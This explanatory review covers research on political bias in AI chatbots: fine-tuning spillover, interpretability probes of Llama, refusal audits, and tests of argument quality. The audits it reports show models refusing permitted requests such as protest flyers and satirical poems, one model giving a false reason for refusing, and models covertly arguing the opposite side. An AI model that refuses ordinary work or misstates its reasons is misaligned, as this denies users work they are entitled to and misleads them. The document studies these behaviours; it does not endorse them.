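The researchers wrote 200 questions about economics and had a language model answer each one from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced standpoint. The answers were dry, academic and factually defensible, and named no parties or politicians. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked these models about other subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A judge model scored the political lean of each reply from 0 to 1.

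The right-leaning economics data moved answers on other subjects by an average of 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning data moved them 0.17 to the left. Fifty examples of workplace advice, which tended to explain individual problems in structural terms, moved the model almost as far left as the left-leaning economics data did. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

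Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt to separate the effect of training from that of seeing the data. This reproduced most of the shift on economics but much less of the shift on other subjects, so training has an effect beyond that of examples in a prompt.

The effect varies a good deal with the model and the training data. In Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the shifts were only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data halved the leftward shift in GPT-4.1 and removed most of the rightward one. Some of the effect also looks like shallow word association, since models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" somewhat more often in questions about physical directions.

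This challenges the assumption that post-training affects only the views it covers. Ryan and colleagues' study of national favouritism, described earlier, found little spillover from preference training to subjects its prompts didn't cover, whereas this experiment used SFT on answers with a consistent slant. Safety examples also have a consistent character, so they could plausibly affect subjects nobody meant to restrict, though Graham and colleagues did not test safety data.

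They also measured how extreme the replies were, using 85 prompts that invited far-right views and 85 that invited far-left ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 originally scored 0.09 on the far-right prompts and 0.11 on the far-left ones. The model trained on left-leaning economics scored 0.17 and 0.37, which fits the direction of its training. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.28 and 0.31, so it became more extreme on the left as well as the right. Graham and colleagues distinguish their effect from the general weakening of safety training that fine-tuning often causes, but this result suggests that some of that weakening also occurred.

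The training data contained no extreme views, so the models must have learned them earlier. GPT-4.1 had therefore retained material that its safety tuning normally keeps out of its answers, which supports the idea that opposing views are withheld rather than lost. However, the scores measure only how extreme the replies were, not whether the models could argue well for a radical position such as revolution.

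### How researchers look inside a model

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers for every token in the text. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers call these lists internal states and have two common tools for interpreting them.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal state while processing it. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded the internal states of the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B for 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, and trained a probe to predict each author's party from them. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the probe scored the Republican one higher about 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of tweets.

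Those figures measure different things, because the direct question also covers tweets that give no clue to the author's party, such as holiday greetings. But a rough calculation from the probe's scores suggests that a simple cut-off would still have labelled about five in six tweets correctly, so the model's internal states contain considerably more information about partisanship than its answers do. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present and easy to extract, not that the model uses it when it writes.

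A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each of a model's internal states as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features and hope that each one corresponds to something a person could name. Tam trained an autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once, and read the tweets that activated the most informative features. Five features had clear political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or advocacy on abortion and guns. A dictionary reflects the model and text used to train it, so it may describe a different model badly.

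### Partisan structure before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) used these tools to compare Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured where each version's internal states fell on the partisan axis the probe had found.

The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25, while the tuned model's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39. In its texts, the base model called Medicare for All a disaster and abortion access a right, and wrote about a conservative think tank in the think tank's own voice. The tuned model described each subject neutrally or set out the arguments on both sides.

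All five political features were inactive in the tuned model on all 84 prompts, though they were active on a few prompts in the base model. The number of distinct features in use fell from 706 to 244. Tam then strengthened individual features in both models. Strengthening a political feature gave the base model's text a matching slant, but the tuned model's text stayed balanced.

Tam concludes that post-training left the partisan structure in place but severed its connection to the model's output. The first claim is well supported, because the probe works on the tuned model and the political features still respond when that model reads partisan tweets. "Severed" is probably too strong, because in *The Amplifying Mirror* changes along the whole partisan axis altered the tuned model's text, which suggests that post-training weakened the connection.

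Tam built both the probe and the autoencoder on the tuned model, which also weakens the comparison with the base model. Tam warns that the base model's scores therefore can't be read as partisan positions. Some of the base model's wider range, and some of its 706 features, may come from this mismatch between the tools and the model.

Tam's prompts also named no viewpoint. The political features stayed inactive on "Medicare for All would", which is evidence about default answers. It does not show whether those features would become active if a user asked for the conservative case against the policy, and steerability depends on that. The study also covers all of Llama's post-training and cannot separate the effects of the safety data from those of the rest.

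### Refusals and a shortage of features

Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse* (revised June 2026), asked the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to respond to 126 political statements on 12 topics as a liberal or as a conservative. Some prompts also included arguments for one side. Gemma usually complied with both instructions, but Llama often refused to answer as a conservative, particularly on contentious social questions.

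People generally attribute such refusals to safety training, but Kabir argues that a model may also refuse because it lacks the internal features needed to reason from the requested view. Using other researchers' published sparse autoencoders, Kabir found that an average statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. When Kabir disabled the 71 most important political features in Gemma, its refusals rose sharply on most topics.

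The 7.3 figure is less informative than it looks because it counts every feature that a political statement activates, including features unrelated to politics. When Kabir counted only features that distinguished liberal from conservative answers, Gemma had roughly twice as many as Llama. After a further selection, Gemma had 71 and Llama had 16.

The dictionaries differ as well. Kabir described a tuned Llama model using a dictionary from *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which was trained on the base model. The Gemma dictionary came from *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which also trained some dictionaries on the tuned Gemma 2 9B. *Llama Scope* also used a different design, a variant of one that limits how many features can be active at once, which could lower Llama's count regardless of what the model contains. Kabir replies that both dictionaries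 were the same size and came from similar text, which helps but doesn't remove the differences in design or in the models they came from.

The experiment with disabled features is stronger evidence because it measures the effect of changing a single model. It shows that damage to a model's internal features can lead to refusals. Kabir notes that the altered Gemma sometimes failed to follow instructions at all, so the damage may have been fairly general. Disabling 71 unrelated features would show whether disabling the political features in particular mattered. Even if it did, Llama's refusals could have a different cause.

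Safety training would explain Llama's refusals at least as well. If Llama lacked the means to argue as a conservative, its answers would probably be weak or confused on most topics, including technical ones such as tax. Its refusals instead cluster on contentious social questions, as one would expect if it had learned to avoid statements that might offend.

### Can both be right?

Tam and Kabir both found few political features active in the same tuned Llama model, but they interpret the inactive features differently. Kabir treats them as missing abilities and reports a shortage of political features. Tam finds the model's political structure intact, and treats the inactive features as abilities that the model has stopped using.

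On that point, Tam's reading has better support, because Kabir compared two tuned models without measuring either before tuning. Llama might have had fewer political features than Gemma from the start, or it might have lost them in post-training. Tam's base model wrote fluent conservative prose about Medicare for All, so Llama had probably learned to do this before post-training. If the tuned model no longer can, post-training is the likely reason, and the probe suggests that post-training suppressed the knowledge more than erased it.

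Kabir could still be right about a loss that Tam did not measure. Telling Republican tweets from Democratic ones takes much less knowledge than arguing well for either party. A model could lose some of the detail that makes an argument convincing and still distinguish the parties, and a probe for party labels would not detect the loss.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results with the recognition failures in Dierking and colleagues' experiments. Laubrock compared probes with models' own answers in six base models and their tuned versions. One task was judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and on average post-training made the answers worse. Another task was judging whether negated statements were true. The probes were nearly perfect in every model,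 and post-training improved the answers of several models that had done poorly.

In both tasks, post-training mainly changed how the model turned information into an answer, making answers worse in one task and better in the other. Laubrock also found that a small amount of training could determine whether answers improved or worsened. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the training data improved judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed them for chat messages.

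None of these tasks was political, but the same mechanism would explain why Dierking and colleagues' models failed to recognise the opposing view and then recovered so quickly. Their recognition test relied on the models' answers, so a model could fail it even if its internal states still distinguished the two sides. Even a "can't" failure would then mean that the model still had the knowledge but failed to use it. Researchers could test this directly by running a probe on those models before and after the one-sided training. They would need new probes for radical views, because it is unclear where someone who wants to abolish private property or restore the monarchy would fall on an axis that separates Republicans from Democrats.

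## Audits of deployed chatbots: which contentious requests they refuse

Auditors of chatbots send large numbers of contentious requests to the models that companies offer and count how many get an answer, mostly without examining what happens inside the models. Three such audits cover most of the large developers. Two of them report fairly similar refusal rates, although the rankings based on those rates seem to contradict each other.

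### What the auditors ask for

The largest audit, SpeechMap, asks models to write contentious texts and has collected about 569,000 responses from 269 models. A pseudonymous developer, xlr8harder, created it, and donations fund it. When it launched in 2025, its requests covered nearly 500 themes, including satire, civil protest and criticism of religion, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. xlr8harder describes many of them as "intentionally provocative, offensive or immoral".

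The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, sent 64 milder prompts to each of eight models in August and September 2025. It chose subjects of ordinary public debate, such as transgender athletes in women's sport and who is responsible for the war in Ukraine. In 24 of the prompts it asked for the arguments that supporters of a position give, and in the other 40 it asked for a Facebook post promoting a position.

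*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports the Oversight Board's March 2026 test of ten models from six companies. The Board is a body of experts that rules on disputed content decisions at Meta, the owner of Facebook. It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about authorities in ten places, opinions on those authorities, and texts about violence against them. It repeated each request five times and got 13,524 usable responses. A Meta-funded trust pays for the Board, and one of the models was Meta's, but the Board reports that Meta had no role in the research.

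Few of these requests ask for a radical position. Thailand punishes criticism of its king, for example, but such criticism is legal and unremarkable in Australia, where the Board's queries came from. SpeechMap comes closest to testing radical positions, with requests to argue for outlawing religions. In its launch data, models complied with 10.5% of such requests about Judaism, 18.5% about Islam, 27.4% about Christianity and 68.5% about witchcraft.

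Models also argued for traditional gender roles 61% of the time, but for those roles with the genders reversed 92.6% of the time. Reversing the roles would break more sharply with existing institutions, so refusals in this case seem to depend more on which group a text might offend than on how radical it is. How extreme the demand is can matter too. Models argued for banning AI because of the risk of weapons of mass destruction 92.7% of the time, but only 75% of the time when the request also called for destroying all existing AI models.

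### How often models refuse

Across all of SpeechMap's data, models completed 63.6% of requests, denied 28.3% and evaded 7.4%. These averages are a poor guide to what a typical user experiences, because they give a little-used small model from 2023 the same weight as a popular new one. Completion rates varied widely between models. Mistral 3 Large completed 98.1% of requests and xAI's Grok 4 completed 98%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 29% and Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 21%. Models from the same company can also differ a lot, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed 51%.

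Refusals were rarer in the think tank's test, at about 17% of prompts on average. Grok 4 accepted all 64 prompts, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1 each accepted 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 91%. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each accepted 80%, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 73%, and Alibaba's Qwen3 accepted 53%.

Refusal rates had been much higher in the think tank's earlier test, which *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) described in February 2024. Most chatbots then refused more than 40% of prompts, and they were often willing to argue for one side of an issue but not the other, according to the extract published under the same title on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Among the three companies tested both times, Anthropic's acceptance rate rose from 36% to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91% and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%. The 2025 test used more prompts,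 so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the changes for Anthropic and Google are probably too large for the new prompts to explain entirely.

In 2025, refusals depended heavily on the type of text requested. All six models from American and French companies accepted all 24 requests for arguments, and their only refusals were of Facebook posts. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 17 of the 40 posts and GPT-5 refused 13. The Oversight Board similarly found that most models refused to write protest flyers more often than satirical limericks. This particularly hurts dissenters, since a campaigner usually needs a leaflet more than a summary of the arguments.

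A model that lists the arguments for a position but declines to write a post arguing for it evidently still has the material to do so. Such refusals are therefore poor evidence for the idea, discussed earlier, that a model refuses because it lacks the necessary internal features.

The think tank sent each prompt only once, in English, with no follow-up. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 47 prompts and GPT-5 accepted 51, so repeating the test could easily reverse their order. A reversal is much less likely between models with a larger gap, such as Grok 4 and Qwen3.

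### What counts as a refusal

Auditors have to decide how to score an answer that is neither a clear refusal nor what the user wanted. The Future of Free Speech counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, but accepted one that did the task and added counterarguments. The Oversight Board counted a flattering or neutral poem as a refusal if the user had asked for satire.

SpeechMap uses a language model to make these decisions. For most of its history the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. When xlr8harder looked for a cheaper replacement, most of the candidates agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of a test sample. That figure understates agreement on the full data, because the sample contained 100 answers from each scoring category plus 100 more completed ones, so evasive answers, the hardest to judge, were heavily overrepresented. Rejudging the whole collection with the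 replacement, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, changed only about 5% of the verdicts. Many of the changes cancelled out, and the overall share of completed requests moved by 0.14 percentage points.

Scores for individual models changed more. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 27.1% to 20.8%, while Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. Anthropic's overall score fell by 3.6 points, the largest change for any developer. Using an xAI model to grade xAI's competitors is an obvious weakness, although the published changes do not show that it favours xAI. Others can check the verdicts because the data is public. PITTI's *Speechmap collection* contains about two million judgements that several models made of SpeechMap responses, along with some human judgements.

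A model can also accept a request and then argue for the opposite side. *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025), a companion study to the think tank's 2025 audit, tested for this. The study used 50 headlines from US news sites to generate 264 questions, such as whether the government should keep funding public broadcasting. For each question, four models wrote a direct answer and a social media post arguing "yes", then did the same for "no". No model refused any request outright.

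However, when Greene and Shapiro asked for a post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 each argued "yes" 22% of the time. When asked to argue "yes", GPT-4o argued "no" in 11% of posts and DeepSeek V3 in 13%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 switched sides in 2–6% of posts. GPT-4o also argued for free speech principles in four of five posts that were meant to oppose them. DeepSeek turned a claim that China was destabilising the Middle East into a defence of China's respect for international law.

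Greene and Shapiro treat these switches as a soft form of moderation. That seems right for the post about China, but some of the others may be mistakes. One question asked whether event organisers should always put safety first, and a post arguing "no" would be an odd request. The instructions for posts were also more complicated than those for direct answers, where GPT-4o took the "no" side 95% of the time. GPT-4o also classified the responses and agreed with human coders in 89% of cases, so classification error could explain much of the 11% figure. It probably can't explain the 22%, since the same classifier found so few switches by Gemini and Grok.

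### Why the rankings clash

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ranks GPT-5 second, Claude Sonnet 4 third and Mistral's model sixth out of eight models. SpeechMap's first ranking of companies placed Mistral second, OpenAI 16th and Anthropic 18th out of 19. The table also gives the share of prompts each company's model accepted in the think tank's test.

| Company | The Future of Free Speech: overall rank (of 8) | The Future of Free Speech: prompts accepted | SpeechMap: first company rank (of 19) |
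|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 80% | 16 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 73% | 18 |
| Google | 4 | 91% | 7 |
| Mistral AI | 6 | 95% | 2 |

The think tank's audit and SpeechMap rank these five companies in the same order by prompts accepted: xAI, Mistral, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the difference between their overall rankings therefore comes from the other factors the think tank includes.

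The prompts account for only 16 of the 66 possible points in its score. The rest cover other criteria, including a company's stated commitment to free speech, its openness about training, its terms of use and its support for AI literacy. Mistral scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5 on the prompts but 12 points lower on the other criteria. It got no points for its commitment to free speech or for information about training, while OpenAI got five for each. These criteria are reasonable to measure, since a company without a public commitment could change course without notice. But the prompt results alone are more useful than the total score for finding out which chatbot will write a contentious essay.

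Even then, the rates differ widely. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 73% of the think tank's prompts, while the later Sonnet 4.6 completed 29% of SpeechMap's. This is probably mainly because SpeechMap's requests are more provocative, though the audits also tested different versions and scored answers differently.

SpeechMap ranks companies by a moving average over six months of model releases, with recent models counting most, so a single model can lower a company's rank. xAI lost first place to Mistral after releasing Grok 4.20, which completed 98.2% of requests when it reasoned before answering but only 62.6% when it did not. In the same update, Google rose to third and Anthropic fell to 20th. Companies have since released newer models, so any of these positions may be out of date.

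### Criticism of repressive governments

The Oversight Board found that the models refused, on average, 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about authorities in places that enforce laws against criticising them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The average was 14% for places that don't enforce such laws (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive group. The confidence interval is very wide (2.8 to 27), probably because there were only ten places. The result is therefore good evidence that the groups differ, but it doesn't show precisely by how much.

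Refusal rates also differed widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of requests about the permissive group and 30% about the restrictive one. The rates were 0% and 30% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 16% and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 refused about equally often in both cases (23% and 24%), and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused. Claude Opus 4.1 refused more than half of the requests even for permissive places, which raised the average for that group to 14%. The other nine models averaged about 9%.

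The report's breakdown of refusals about Taiwan gives several models rates that do not match those in the main text. Swapped labels would explain the differences, if the Gemini and DeepSeek models were switched with each other and so were the two GPT-5 models. The rates for the two Claude models match.

Some models also gave false reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against the Saudi crown prince, and at least once said it could not criticise any specific political leader. But it wrote all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Saudi Arabia would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

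When the Board asked for opinions, models refused 41% of requests about each group, but their answers differed. They more often recommended supporting the permissive governments, and more often advised against protesting in the restrictive countries. The advice against protesting in restrictive countries was mostly cautionary. Of the 232 responses that gave it, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 that advised against protesting in permissive places. The advice may be sensible for someone in Riyadh, but it is much less useful to someone planning a protest outside a Saudi embassy abroad.

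The Board accessed the models through programming interfaces and switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so its results better isolate the models' own behavior but are less like what people experience. At SpeechMap's launch, AIM Research reported that a filter on Microsoft's Azure service blocked nearly 60% of prompts, whatever the underlying model would have done. But the Future of Free Speech repeated 12 prompts per model by hand in chat interfaces and found no significant difference in refusals.

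### What causes the refusals

State censorship is the clearest cause of refusals by Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 were the only models in the think tank's test that refused any of the requests for arguments. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused five of the 24 and Qwen3 refused six, all on subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of Uyghurs or Taiwan. The Future of Free Speech's *That Violates My Policies* describes Chinese rules that require models to conform to "socialist core values". DeepSeek-V3.1's overall acceptance rate was the same as GPT-5's, so the totals alone don't show this pattern.

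An audit that counts only refusals can miss censorship. The two DeepSeek models in the Oversight Board's test almost never declined to give a political opinion, so such an audit would score them as open on the subject of China's leaders and institutions. But when asked about that subject, one model gave a favourable answer every time and the other did so 84% of the time.

Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. Both models are American, so China's rules for its own companies can't directly explain the refusals, but legal caution might. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to criticise the king, and many companies instruct users not to break local laws. But the Board warns that models' stated reasons are not reliable, and the pattern of refusals fits the law only loosely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama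 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan, although Turkey is in the restrictive group. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests to criticise the authorities in Taiwan, which protects free speech well, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems, regardless of the law.

Governments can also influence models through the text they learn from, a possibility that a study in *Nature* examined in May 2026. Where criticism is a crime, people publish less of it, and state media publish a lot of praise. A model trained on such text might learn, without any decision by the developer, that people rarely mock the King of Cambodia and that doing so is dangerous. The Board suggests that training text might explain some of the weaker differences it found, and that later training more likely explains the consistent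 ones.

Greene and Shapiro argue that large commercial models probably learn from much the same text, so differences between them must come from the companies' design choices. Their conclusion is plausible, but the premise is hard to check because none of the eight companies that the Future of Free Speech examined disclosed its training data. Comparisons between models from the same company are more convincing. Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the requests to criticise restrictive governments, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30%. Unless Google trained the two on very different text, most of that gap must come from something else in their development.

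The best evidence that developers can change refusal rates comes from xAI's Grok 4 Fast. In SpeechMap's first test, the model completed 77.9% of requests without reasoning and 77.5% with reasoning, well below the usual level for xAI's models. xAI then changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's request, and asked for a new test. The completion rates rose to 97.9% without reasoning and 94.1% with reasoning. The model was evidently able to write most of the texts it had been refusing.

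Reasoning has a similar effect, though usually a smaller one than in Grok 4.20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 36% of requests with reasoning and 29% without. xlr8harder suggests that training a model to reason can change other behaviour if developers don't monitor it, or that xAI may have adjusted Grok 4.20's refusals only in its reasoning mode. Either way, two people who send the same request to the same model can get different results because of a setting unrelated to politics.

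These audits can't settle how much safety tuning contributed to the original refusals, because none of them varied the safety data on its own. Overriding refusals with a system prompt doesn't identify their cause either, since a system prompt can do that whatever the cause. The models refused more often to write posts and flyers than to list arguments, which does point towards safety tuning, because companies worry about people using chatbots to produce propaganda at scale, and a finished post is more useful for that. Published rules are a weaker explanation, since the think tank gave the terms of use of Mistral, Google and OpenAI the same low score, yet their models accepted 95%, 91% and 80% of prompts.

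### The opposite error

An audit that counts every refusal as a failure gives the highest score to a model that never refuses anything. The Attempt to Persuade Eval tests for the opposite error by measuring how willing models are to try to persuade people towards harmful ends. A model that complied with every request would do very badly on this test, even though it would do very well on SpeechMap. xlr8harder partly acknowledges this problem, writing that 100% was never meant to be the goal.

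In its test, the Oversight Board also asked the models for arguments justifying violence against the authorities and for satirical poems depicting or endorsing it. Six of the ten models refused more than 97% of these requests. Gemini 3 Flash (72%) and Grok 4 Fast (73%) refused least, and they were also the only two that never refused to write ordinary criticism. Gemini 3 Flash supplied a justification for violence 46% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 18% of the time.

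The other models suggest that developers can avoid most of this apparent trade-off, since models can evidently distinguish a rude limerick about a president from a call to attack one. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer and limerick about the permissive governments and still refused 91% of the requests involving violence. DeepSeek-R1 refused 4% of the flyers and limericks and more than 97% of the requests involving violence.

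Justifications of violence are harder to separate from legitimate argument. Gemini 3 Flash's answers drew on the right to revolution, the social contract, just war theory and tyrannicide, which are long-standing subjects in political philosophy. Some radical positions depend on them, so a model that refuses every request to justify violence will also refuse a student who needs to make the case for a centuries-old revolution.

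## Tests of argument quality: how well models make a case they do not favour

SpeechMap counts a request as completed regardless of how good the resulting essay is, but a student who needs the best case for a revolution also needs the chatbot to argue it well. Researchers have studied the quality of such texts less directly than they have studied refusals, partly because they first have to decide what makes a case good.

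### Two standards

Steelmanning means stating the strongest case for a position one does not hold. The writer may repair weak arguments or replace them with better ones, and the natural judge of the result is a well-informed reader who has not taken a side.

The ideological Turing test measures whether people who hold a position would believe a text was written by one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed it in a 2011 Econlib post, adapting Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. Paul Krugman had suggested in an interview that liberals can explain conservative views but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, wanted to settle this by experiment. He would join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one was not a liberal. Krugman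 would do the same among five libertarians. A perfect impostor would get about one vote in six, the same as if the readers had guessed.

A text can argue persuasively for a view without passing as the work of someone who holds it, or pass without being persuasive, although Caplan's description of passing as stating opposing views "as clearly and persuasively as their proponents" makes the two standards sound alike. Suppose a chatbot has to argue for replacing an elected parliament with a hereditary monarch. It might write that politicians, like tenants, have little reason to maintain what they don't own, while a king who will leave the country to his children will borrow less and invest more, as an owner would. An economist might consider this the strongest case available. A traditional monarchist could well reject it, because he believes a king rules by right of descent and owes a duty to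 God and to the dead, whether or not he manages the public debt well. The chatbot's argument would also support selling the country to a company, which few monarchists want. An essay about descent and sacred duty might pass among monarchists but persuade no one else.

A model asked to make the best case for a radical position could also argue for a more moderate one without saying so. Asked to argue for abolishing private property, it might produce an excellent case for a heavy land tax, which would leave the land privately owned. A general reader might rate the essay highly, and perhaps only a socialist would object to the substitution.

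Tone also affects whether readers find an argument authentic. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), a libertarian describes trying to write as a liberal. More readers found the attempt unconvincing than convincing, which he attributes partly to their knowing his real views and partly to his using little aggressive rhetoric. A chatbot trained to be measured has the same disadvantage on tone. Readers may also recognise a chatbot's prose whatever it argues, so a fair test has to distinguish doubts that a monarchist wrote the text from doubts that any human did.

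### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists passing the ideological Turing test among the company's goals for its models, but the evaluation it describes measures something narrower. The evaluation uses 1,350 pairs of prompts, and each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis and funny stories.

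Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers in three ways. The even-handedness score measures whether both sides get helpful answers of similar depth, engagement and evidence. The opposing-perspectives score is the share of answers that acknowledge the other side, for instance with a "however". The third is the refusal rate.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
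| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt, while the Claude models had one instructing them to be even-handed, so the comparison with GPT-5 probably favours Claude.

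Later Claude models have scored about as well or slightly better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) gives Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of something.

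Anthropic graded its own and competitors' models with its own Sonnet 4.5, which could bias the results, so it repeated some of the grading with other models. GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness as Sonnet 4.5 for 92% of the pairs checked, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Much of that agreement could be chance, because the six models averaged about 90% for even-handedness, and two graders who each passed pairs at random at that rate would agree just over 80% of the time. However, two competitors' models scored highest, and the prompts and grading instructions are public, so crude favouritism would be easy to expose.

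The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes where the graders differed, based on 250 prompts. They differed most over Llama 4, so its score, the most striking in the table, is the least certain. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was only that the issue is complex and people disagree about it, while Claude marked such pairs as failures. The graders therefore differed on evasive answers, which are one of the main faults such a test needs to catch.

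The more serious limitation for radical views is the choice of topics. Anthropic says it focused on current US political discourse, and a major party could hold either position in a typical pair. A model could score 100% without being able to write a paragraph that a monarchist or a socialist would accept. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for even-handedness but completed only 29% of SpeechMap's more provocative requests when it did not reason first. The evaluation also compares the two answers with each other, not with a good advocate's work, so two equally bland essays could pass.

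The opposing-perspectives score conflicts with the ideological Turing test. Anthropic counts a higher score as better, but committed advocates seldom concede the other side's points, and a student who asked for a one-sided essay may not want those concessions either. Some of the character traits on which Anthropic has trained Claude also conflict with the test. One is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. This is a reasonable rule for default answers, but if it carries over to essays that users request, it would teach the model to fail the test. Anthropic has not published a measurement of whether it carries over.

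### What the user brings to the conversation

A model can do well on paired prompts by agreeing with whoever is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that all ten models tested shifted their stance towards the side suggested by the prompt. Changing contested terms (a difference like that between "estate tax" and "death tax") moved the average answer by 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and changing the premise moved it by 1.14. The choice of terms alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for models with public weights and 4.2% for closed ones. A user who writes like a socialist may therefore get a more socialist answer, but this does little for a reader who has never met the view.

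In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) kept the wording neutral and varied the evidence. They took 107 disputed questions from an Encyclopaedia Britannica website, along with about a thousand human-written arguments, roughly half for each side. Models had to choose a side when the prompt contained no arguments, arguments for one side only, a three-to-one majority for one side, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered every question, and four more answered the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

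Most models readily changed their positions in response to the arguments they were shown. Without any arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues. It favoured removal every time when it saw only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97% of the time when it saw only arguments against. Adding a single opposing argument could also change a model's answer. Llama 3.1 405B always condemned the Affordable Care Act after reading only criticism of it, but did so just 6.7% of the time once the researchers added one argument in the law's favour.

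The overall open-mindedness scores range from 5 to 11 out of 100, on an odd scale that gives the most weight to changing sides when the arguments are balanced. Under the published formula, even a model that always followed the majority of the arguments it was shown would score at most 33.

When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side 83% of the time on gun control and 77% on American socialism. Triedman and Shmatikov found that the refusals disappeared once the prompt contained arguments, even balanced ones. They suspect that Anthropic trained the model not to answer questions about its own political views, which seems likely. Since supplying arguments was enough to end the refusals, they are poor evidence that the model lacked knowledge. The test recorded only which side a model chose, though, so we can't tell whether Opus 4 could have argued well for socialism. The findings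 also suggest a practical limit for dissenters, since a chatbot that searches the web will be swayed by the results, which may not include marginal views.

### Recognising and rebuilding arguments

To write as an adherent, a model has to distinguish the arguments adherents actually use from others on the same side. PERSPECTRA, the collection of opinions described earlier, tests part of this ability. Nie and colleagues gave 12 models and a human comparison group three tasks: counting the distinct opinions in a passage, matching a rewritten argument to the original opinion, and deciding which side a mixed passage favoured overall.

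| Task | Best model | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact count of opinions | 36% | 29% | 44% |
| Matched to the right opinion | 85% | 75% | 91% |
| Matched to the right side | 95% | 81% | 94% |
| Overall side of a mixed passage | 76% | 76% | 86% |

In the matching task, models were better at identifying the correct side than the correct argument. For example, they confused the claim that trophy hunting pays for conservation with the claim that it benefits local communities. A similar mistake would be to treat "owners exploit workers" and "wealth is too unequal" as the same objection to private property. A social democrat might accept only the second, so a Marxist would notice if it replaced the first.

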